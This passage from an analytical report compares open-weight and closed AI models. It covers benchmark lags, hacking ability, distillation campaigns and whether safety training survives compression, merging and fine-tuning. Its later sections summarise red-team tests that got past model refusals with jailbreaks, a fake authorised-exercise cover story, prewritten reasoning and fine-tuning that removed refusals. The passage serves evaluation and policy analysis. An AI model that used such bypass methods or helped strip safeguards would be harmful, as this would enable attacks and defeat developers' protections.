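| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, three simulated networks | About 5 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The biggest known difference in the gap between open and closed models is between public and private benchmarks. Anyone can read a public benchmark's questions, so they may end up in developers' training data, while the makers of a private benchmark keep its questions secret. An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 set a series of score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model crossing each threshold.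 The current gap was roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

CAISI also found a larger gap on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's own private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

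The obvious explanation is that open-model developers train towards the public tests more than closed labs do, either deliberately or by failing to filter the questions out of their data. If so, the private figure is more accurate, and the gap on everyday work might be even larger. But flaws in the testing could account for some of the difference. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to much of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped closed models reach its thresholds early.

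The 17-benchmark analysis and AISI also differ on the trend. The analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. AISI found that the gap in hacking was shrinking. Both could be right, since open models may be catching up in hacking while falling behind in other fields.

Benchmark scores vary somewhat by chance, so the first model to cross a threshold has often scored a little above its true level. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early by luck. This makes the lag between closed and open models look longer than it is, probably by a modest amount.

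**Weak elicitation.** An evaluator who gets less out of open models than their users do will overstate the lag. Evaluators call the work of getting a model's best performance out of it "elicitation", and its effect can be larger than the lag itself. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex use ten million tokens (word fragments) per task instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that is about ten months of progress. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower when CAISI left out the prompt wording that Zhipu recommends. AISI made no special effort to tune the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

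Closed labs often use a stronger model internally before they announce it, and sometimes they never release it. Edwards and Emberson can only include models with enough public scores, so they say their estimate probably understates the true gap. Unreleased models should count when measuring how long Chinese developers take to equal American ones, but not when measuring how long the public waits for an open version of something it can already use.

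Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available in October 2026 and published its weights in November. An analyst can measure the lag to either date, and when lags are only a few months, a few weeks noticeably change the result.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and expected another company to release a model with similar hacking abilities in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Another closed model, GPT-5.5, seemed to match it within weeks. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network attack in two runs out of ten, compared with three out of ten for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later showed that GPT-5.5 had seemed closer to Mythos Preview than it was, because some of the early comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos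 Preview. The April version, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders, was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

The first open-weight candidate to match Mythos Preview was GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. That puts the release of the weights at about 28 August. If GLM-5.3 does match Mythos Preview, the lag is 129 days (4.2 months) to the announcement and about 143 days (4.7 months) to the weights. Both are shorter than the low end of Anthropic's forecast.

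Whether GLM-5.3, an open model, matches the closed Mythos Preview depends on the test. Fasano and colleagues compared the two at building working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times (12.2%) and Mythos Preview 56 times (13.7%).

A difference of six successes is well within chance. If both models had the same underlying success rate, the best estimate of it would be 106 successes in 820 attempts, or 12.9%. The standard error of the difference between two samples of 410 is then

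√(0.129 × 0.871 × (1/410 + 1/410)) = 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference of 1.5 points is only 0.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 53% of the time.

That doesn't prove they are equally good. The 95% confidence interval runs from GLM-5.3 being 3 points better to Mythos Preview being 6 points better, and at success rates this low, 6 points would be a large advantage. The calculation also assumes the attempts are independent, and they probably aren't. ExploitBench, a standard test of this skill, has 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code, so the 410 attempts were probably ten at each. A model that can exploit a particular flaw once can often do it again. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how the models would do on new vulnerabilities than results from 410 different ones would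 be.

A total also doesn't show how the successes are spread. Fifty-six successes could come from a model that exploits six flaws nearly every time, or from one that exploits 21 flaws about a quarter of the time. An attacker who can keep trying would much prefer the second model. Anthropic reported that in early ExploitBench results, Mythos Preview gained full control through 21 of the 41 flaws at least once, while no other model tested under the same conditions gained it through any.

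Zhipu's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, compare GLM-5.3 with the slightly stronger Mythos 5. On CyberGym, where models have to trigger known flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards a full exploit, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, far behind Mythos 5's 78.0%. I give the CyberGym result little weight because Epoch considers that benchmark essentially saturated. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in CAISI's own run of ExploitBench, close to GLM-5.3's score, but CAISI and Zhipu may not have run the test in the same way.

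GLM-5.3 can build exploits outside the standard benchmarks. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it worked backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. That makes it dangerous, but no one ran Mythos Preview on the same task for comparison.

Epoch's figure of six to seven months is longer than 143 days, which may be partly because Epoch counted back from October and not from GLM-5.3's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the result as comparing "today's" best open model with the closed models of six to seven months ago. When Epoch published the estimate on 16 October, seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Mythos Preview was 192 days old, or 6.3 months. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release would give a date around early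 February, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out.

The index also covers more than browser exploits. For example, it includes AISI's simulated networks, where the previous GLM model did worse than on short tasks. A model can match Mythos Preview at one skill and still have a lower overall score.

A slightly lower score wouldn't change the lag, though, unless an earlier closed model had also reached that score. The formula would still count from 7 April, the date for Mythos Preview. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so an open model could probably be a good deal weaker and still be measured from that date. If Opus 4.6 had already reached GLM-5.3's overall score, for example, the lag to the release of GLM-5.3's weights would be 204 days, or 6.7 months, which would fit Epoch's estimate.

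## What shortens the delay: cheaper training, published methods and distillation

Most companies that publish leading open-weight models have far less computing power than competing closed labs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet on general tests the best open models are only about four to six months behind. Training gets cheaper every year, developers publish many of their methods, and anyone who can buy answers from a strong model can train another model on them. Some of these causes can explain much more of the catching up than others.

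### Cheaper training

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls to chips that do more operations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer operations. They put both into one formula:

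p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on computing, f_h converts money into operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is the performance of the finished model. Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spender benefits from this too. By the time a mid-sized company can afford to train a model with some new ability, the company that had that ability first has a more capable model, and its models have improved further by the time an individual can afford to train one with the same ability.

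The model has no numbers in it, but the trends that Pilz and colleagues cite are enough for a rough calculation. Chips doubled their operations per dollar about every two years, and better image-recognition algorithms halved the computing needed every nine months. Together these cut the cost of a given result about 3.6-fold a year. If the leader's budget is R times the follower's, and costs fall by a factor of g each year, the follower reaches the leader's level after

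delay = ln R / ln g

years. On these figures, a company with $10 million reaches the level of a $100 million model 1.8 years later, and a group with $100,000 reaches it after 5.4 years. The delay stays the same from year to year if the budgets do. Each time the leader doubles its budget and the follower doesn't, the delay grows by about six and a half months.

So a tenfold difference in budget should produce a delay of about 22 months, several times longer than the delay analysts measure. Training costs would have to fall a hundredfold a year for cheaper training alone to cut the delay to six months. The estimate is crude, because image recognition differs from language modelling and labs may differ less in the computing they use for a single training run than in their total spending. But only a large error could account for a gap of that size. Cheaper training is a much better explanation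 for why an ability eventually reaches almost everyone than for why open labs get it within half a year.

Pilz and colleagues note some exceptions. Followers catch up completely where extra performance stops being useful, as with handwritten digits, which classifiers could recognize with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. The basic model also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, which is true only if developers share them. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

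### Published methods

OpenAI showed with o1-preview in September 2024 that a model could become much better at mathematics by reasoning at length before it answered, but it didn't publish the training method. DeepSeek published a method for training such a model in January 2025, along with the weights of its model R1.

The core of DeepSeek's method is an algorithm called GRPO, which its researchers had introduced a year earlier. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward, r. The algorithm then compares each answer with its own group:

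advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO saves the expense of the additional model, often as large as the one in training, that a common older method needed to estimate how well each answer should have done.

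Other groups soon tried the method. Four days after R1's release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, posted TinyZero, a small model they had trained in the same way, for less than $30, to solve an arithmetic puzzle. It began to check and revise its own attempts. In March, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a more serious reproduction on a 32-billion-parameter model.

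The team's first attempt with plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model of the same size. DeepSeek's report had left out important details, so the team had to work out its own fixes, such as skipping questions on which the model's attempts were all right or all wrong, since these give the algorithm nothing to compare. With the fixes, the model reached 50% in half as many training steps. A good public description therefore saved other developers the search for the main idea, but a skilled team still needed about two more months to make it work. The team then published its fixes.

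A rough description of a model is sometimes enough to build a similar one. In 2021, within seven months of Google DeepMind unveiling AlphaFold 2, academics who knew only the outline of its design built RoseTTAFold, which also predicts the shapes of proteins. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI has also heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic rebuilt a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

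Chinese labs have published more than American ones in recent years, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) credits this openness with helping them iterate faster. They borrow ideas but also contribute new ones. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called some of DeepSeek's innovations "genuinely new" (Fortune, 2025).

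However, the leading labs can read published methods too, so Epoch AI doubts that shared ideas do much to offset a tenfold disadvantage in computing. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy other labs' training methods.

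### How distillation works

The basic procedure has up to five steps:

1. The developer chooses prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as competition problems or faults in real software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the developer saves that too, since the reasoning contains the method as well as the result.
3. It filters the answers. Software can check mathematics and code automatically, and another model can score the rest.
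4. It fine-tunes the student on the answers that are left. The student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, in the same way that it learned from web pages during pretraining.
5. Often, it continues with reinforcement learning. The student now writes its own answers, and the teacher may grade them against a list of criteria.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University carried out the first four steps in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters found the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because one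 expensive query could be used repeatedly.

"Distillation" originally meant something narrower. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained student models to match the probability that a teacher model gave to every possible answer. A teacher that puts 90% on "cat", 9% on "lynx" and almost nothing on "bus" gives the student more to learn from than the single word "cat". A company can do this with its own models, but a closed model's service doesn't give outsiders the full probabilities, so they have to use the text alone.

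### From copying style to learning to reason

The first well-known student of this kind was Alpaca, which a Stanford team published in March 2023. The team bought 52,000 answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for less than $500 and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them for less than $100. In a blind comparison by the team's members, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times.

That result was misleading. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the small models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But when the researchers measured accuracy, the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training examples didn't cover. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the style misled the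 raters. Training on more of these examples hardly helped, but starting from a stronger base model did.

Distillation then began to use teacher models that write out their reasoning. In January 2025 a team led by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington released s1, a student of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They collected 59,000 questions with worked reasoning and kept 1,000, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% with a method that made it reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53%, one more correct answer out of 30 than training on the 1,000.

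DeepSeek used far more data to train its students of R1, about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's reasoning. It did not train the students with reinforcement learning. GPQA Diamond, in the table below, is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
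| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

These gains are real, because AIME answers are numbers and a confident style can't raise the score. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with extensive reinforcement learning and no teacher. That model scored 47% on AIME, 26 points below the distilled model of the same size, which also took much less computing to train.

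Two differences help reconcile the 2023 and 2025 results. Alpaca's examples were mostly short answers, while the later ones showed how to work through a problem, and the later base models already had a good deal of mathematical knowledge. If a thousand examples work nearly as well as 59,000, they are probably training the student to use knowledge it already has rather than adding more. The table supports this, because all four students learned from the same teacher and the small ones were much weaker, especially at science. A developer that wants a strong student still has to start with a strong base model.

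### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though, and for years the companies rarely enforced the terms against researchers.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies used resellers. DeepSeek had used Claude partly as a grader, the fifth step above. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly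 half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic described a larger, later case in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had collected more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They accused Zhipu of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to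 train Kimi K3.

The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The dates weaken this argument. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the teacher models that the agencies linked to V3 and R1, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. None of those three existed when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later updates. Only older models on the list, such as variants of GPT-4, could have contributed to the original versions.

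### What a campaign costs

None of the accusers has published what the companies paid, but the amount can be roughly estimated. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped train the open model Olmo 3, assumes that each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its mid-priced model at the time, was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If half the tokens were input and half output, the average price was $9 per million.

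| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Fees at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | $14,000 to $34,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | $0.3 to $0.8 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | $1.2 to $2.9 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | $2.6 to $6.5 million |

The token count is the weakest assumption. If a typical exchange was a short chat of 2,000 tokens, the fees would be a fifth of the lower figures. Using the more expensive Opus 4.6 throughout would raise the fees by two thirds. The US agencies also describe a grey market of resellers that charge a fraction of the official price, so the companies may have paid much less than the table shows.

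Even the highest figure is small by industry standards. Pretraining gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small model, cost about $4 million in computing at $2 per chip-hour. The fees don't cover the staff who write the prompts and filter the answers, or the computing to train the student model.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these labs depends "in significant part" on American models. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil its models (Defense One, 2026). A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

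Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in the answer because they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Their evidence may still be right, and Anthropic says it matched some accounts to named researchers. But evidence that a company collected answers doesn't show how much it gained from them. Wildeford and Bearman treat distillation as a national security threat and want sanctions against the companies, but they concede in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that the size of the effect is "unclear and disputed".

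Lambert thinks the effect is real but not "a crucial factor" in what Chinese models can do. He calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible but says the quantities that MiniMax and Moonshot collected could meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of fine-tuning data. But adding a teacher model's answers to an existing training process is difficult, and they sometimes make the student model worse.

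Lambert's main argument is about reinforcement learning, which the best models now need in large amounts. A teacher can supply tasks and grades, but the student has to produce its own attempts, which takes most of the computing. *How distillation is used today*, which Lambert wrote after Kimi K3 came out, describes fine-tuning as only the start of a long process. This fits Zhipu's description of GLM-5, which went through three rounds of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

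Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that Kimi K3's performance could not "be explained away by distillation" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). His remark is more credible because OpenAI is one of the companies that complain about distillation. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee much the same about Chinese labs in general, and pointed to their published research.

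The Chinese government says distillation is a standard technique. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the September accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

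Epoch AI comes closest to putting a number on how much computing distillation saves. It looked at cases such as the models distilled from R1, and Olmo 3, which beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, partly through distillation. It tentatively concluded that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. The savings can be far greater for one narrow skill. On the MATH benchmark, the models distilled from R1 matched models that would have needed over a hundred times as much pretraining.

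Epoch estimates that distillation makes a follower's computing worth "several" times as much. If "several" means four, for example, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to 2.5-fold, and the delay formula from earlier gives about nine months instead of 22. Distillation would then be the largest single factor in catching up, but not the only one. That is compatible with the official's phrase "main reason" and with Lambert's view that the labs have to do most of the work themselves.

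Zhipu's GLM-5.3 roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so Zhipu probably couldn't buy its answers. Zhipu may have learned a good deal from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but some of GLM-5.3's skill at exploits must have come from Zhipu's own training, unless Zhipu had unreported access to Mythos Preview.

### Telling distillation from independent skill

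The cleanest test of distillation's effect would be to train the same base model twice, once with the teacher model's answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the developer can run this test. DeepSeek's comparison of its two 32-billion-parameter models comes close, but the teacher was DeepSeek's own model. No company accused of distilling an American model has published such a comparison.

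Outsiders can use public dates to estimate when Claude Fable 5's answers could have entered Kimi K3's training. Fable 5 was still among Anthropic's newest models on 12 June 2026, when US export restrictions led the company to switch it off worldwide. Moonshot announced K3 about five weeks later. Pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months, so answers from Fable 5 probably reached only the last stages of K3's training. Older Claude and GPT models could have contributed to earlier stages.

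Another way to detect distillation is to compare the words and phrases that each model overuses. Some researchers use these to draw a kind of family tree, and one such tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. This method can show that one model was exposed to another's outputs, but not how much it gained from them. The exposure may be accidental, since the web contains a lot of machine-written text. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data.

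Uneven scores are a weaker clue. The campaigns that Anthropic described concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, so a model that owed most of its ability to them should do noticeably better at those tasks than at others. But a developer that worked hardest on coding would produce the same pattern. Showing that a company used distillation also proves little, because labs now commonly use it to train their own models, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes.

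Base models would provide better evidence. Most of the alleged distillation is used in the stages after pretraining, so a base model's abilities are a fairer measure of what its developer can do alone. If Chinese labs' base models performed as well as American ones trained with the same amount of computing, distillation would be a poor explanation for the narrow gap. But American labs rarely publish their base models, so outsiders have little to compare.

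### Making models harder to distil

Developers first tried to hide their models' reasoning, the part of the output most useful for distillation. OpenAI never showed users o1's full reasoning, and Google stopped showing Gemini's after other developers had trained on it. Distillers then gave the models' answers back to them and asked them to explain, step by step, how someone might have reached those answers. The explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but a student model can still learn from it.

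Detecting the accounts is difficult because each one can look ordinary. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 26 exchanges a day per account over 45 days, which is no more than a busy programmer might make. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, matching timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. The resellers make this harder by mixing the distillers' requests with those of other customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Wildeford and Bearman recommend identity checks for heavy users, which would make replacement accounts more expensive.

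Developers can also make their models' answers less useful for training. The September advisory recommends that companies give suspected distillers shallower reasoning or a different style without telling them. A distiller that didn't notice would spend money on poor data. But an honest customer who was wrongly suspected would also get worse answers without knowing it, and a business that sends thousands of similar requests can look a lot like a distiller. Anthropic says it is developing methods that make its outputs less useful for distillation without harming ordinary users, but it hasn't published results.

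None of these measures affects answers that a company has already collected, which it can reuse for its next model. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while anyone can buy access to a model through a programming interface. A developer could restrict its best models to its own apps or to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Lambert doesn't expect any leading lab to withdraw general access soon, because it is a basic part of what they offer.

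## Whether safety training survives changes to the weights

Someone who downloads a model and runs it unchanged gets all of its safety training. Changing the weights can remove some of that training, even when nobody intends it to. Compression, merging and fine-tuning on harmless material can all weaken refusals. People who set out to remove refusals usually succeed, at a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train.

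### Unaltered copies

An identical copy refuses only as much as its developer trained it to, which may be less than it first appears. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, so its results apply to any identical copy run without the protections of Zhipu's service.

CAISI first tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public "jailbreaks", which are prompts worded to get around refusals. The jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

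Then CAISI gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working exploit but don't mention a victim or a crime. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. CAISI and AISI later found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting this kind of work either. Both models seem to respond more to how malicious a request sounds than to what the finished work could do. Developers can't easily fix this, because a defender testing a browser may ask for the same exploit as a criminal.

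GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI ran the American models with their service-level safeguards switched on, including specialised filters where the developer had set them up, so some of the difference between them and GLM-5.2 may come from the filters rather than the weights.

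Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 in September 2026 covered both unaltered and altered weights. Fasano and colleagues put the model in a simulated world and tried to get it to carry out an attack. It refused when they asked outright. They then tried three conditions, 50 times each, as Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, recounts:

| Condition | Weights | GLM-5.3 complied | 95% confidence interval |
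|---|---|---|---|
| A cover story about an authorised exercise | Unaltered | 64% | 50% to 76% |
| The researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning | Unaltered | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| The researchers had removed the refusals | Altered | 100% | 93% to 100% |

(The intervals treat the 50 attempts as independent.)

Even at the lowest of these rates, someone who keeps trying is likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 64% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of three attempts will work. A closed service might ban the account after failed attempts, but on a private copy they only take time.

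Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. According to Vonk, though, they could try only the cover story on Claude, which refused. Anthropic's programming interface doesn't let customers write the model's reasoning, and customers don't have the weights. So two of the three rows measure what a user of open weights can do, and are little evidence of whether Claude's safety training is better than GLM-5.3's.

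### Compression

The most thorough recent test of compression is *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026). It compared 45 compressed versions of six small models with the originals, measuring the general quality of their answers and how often they refused harmful requests. In nine of the compressed versions, quality held up but the refusal rate fell by at least ten percentage points.

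| Type of compression | Versions tested | Quality held, refusals fell | Largest change in refusals, as graded by an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp formats, about 5 to 8 bits per weight | 16 | 0 | 3 points |
| llama.cpp format, about 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 3 points |
| llama.cpp formats, about 2 to 3 bits | 12 | 2 | 16 points |
| AWQ and GPTQ, 4 bits | 11 | 7 | 57 points |

The method of compression mattered more than the number of bits. At about 4 bits, the format used by llama.cpp hardly changed the models' refusals, while AWQ and GPTQ, two other popular methods, often damaged them seriously. AWQ and GPTQ both use a sample of text to decide which rounding errors matter most. If the sample contains few harmful requests, the rounding may preserve general ability better than refusals. That would explain the pattern, but Kadadekar didn't test it.

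The worst case was the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. After GPTQ compression, its refusals fell by 68 points on the study's direct measure, while its answer-quality score rose by 8. Anyone who checked only quality would have concluded that the compression had worked well. The same method reduced refusals by 12 points in Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model. That model was among the largest in the study, so the results are weak evidence about models a hundred times bigger.

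CAISI skipped this check when it tested GLM-5.2. It ran an 8-bit version, because Zhipu seems to serve that version to its customers, and confirmed that the 8-bit version matched Zhipu's published scores in mathematics and science. Those scores don't measure whether compression changed the model's refusals. Kadadekar's results suggest that 8-bit compression did little harm, but they come from much smaller models.

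Compression doesn't always make a model more compliant. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes strengthened refusals by accident, and moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. Compression can also damage safety training unrelated to refusals. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that models cut to 3 bits gave biased answers on 6% to 21% of the test items they had previously answered without bias. The most resilient model's score on a standard measure of text prediction worsened by less than 11%.

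### Merging

People merge models to combine their skills, for instance to get a chatbot that is also good at mathematics. In the simplest kind of merge, they average the weights of two models that share a base model. Write w for the base model's weights, s for the changes that turned it into a safe chatbot, and m for the changes that turned another copy into a mathematics model. The average is

½(w + s) + ½(w + m) = w + ½s + ½m

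The merged model has only half of the weight change from safety training, plus half of another change that may counteract it. Half may still be enough, since a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights, but nobody can tell without testing the merged model.

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) tested merging on small open models. It found that popular merging methods passed on one parent model's poor safety training along with its expertise, and that merged models stayed safer when the method used examples of safe behaviour. There is less evidence on merging than on compression or fine-tuning, and what there is comes from models far smaller than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

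### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The best-known experiment on harmless fine-tuning is in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot on Alpaca's training examples, which are mostly everyday instructions with helpful answers, after removing the examples that dealt with safety. They tested the model on 330 harmful requests before and after the fine-tuning and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The share of answers that got the worst grade for harmfulness rose from 0.3% to 16%. In the same experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose to about 32%.

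So most of the safety training survived, but a company that fine-tuned a model to write better emails could end up with one that sometimes gave dangerous advice, and might never notice. The damage varies with the data. In later tests by the same group, training Llama 2 to summarise conversations weakened its refusals considerably more than training it on school mathematics did.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a developer's safety tests apply to the exact model tested and can't be assumed to hold for anything made from it. They worry mainly about people who remove safeguards on purpose. Cases where safeguards are lost by accident are a better reason to accept the argument, because the people involved want the safeguards and would probably check them if they knew there was a problem.

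### Deliberate removal

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmful examples. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 50%. A hundred examples raised Llama 2's rate to 80%.

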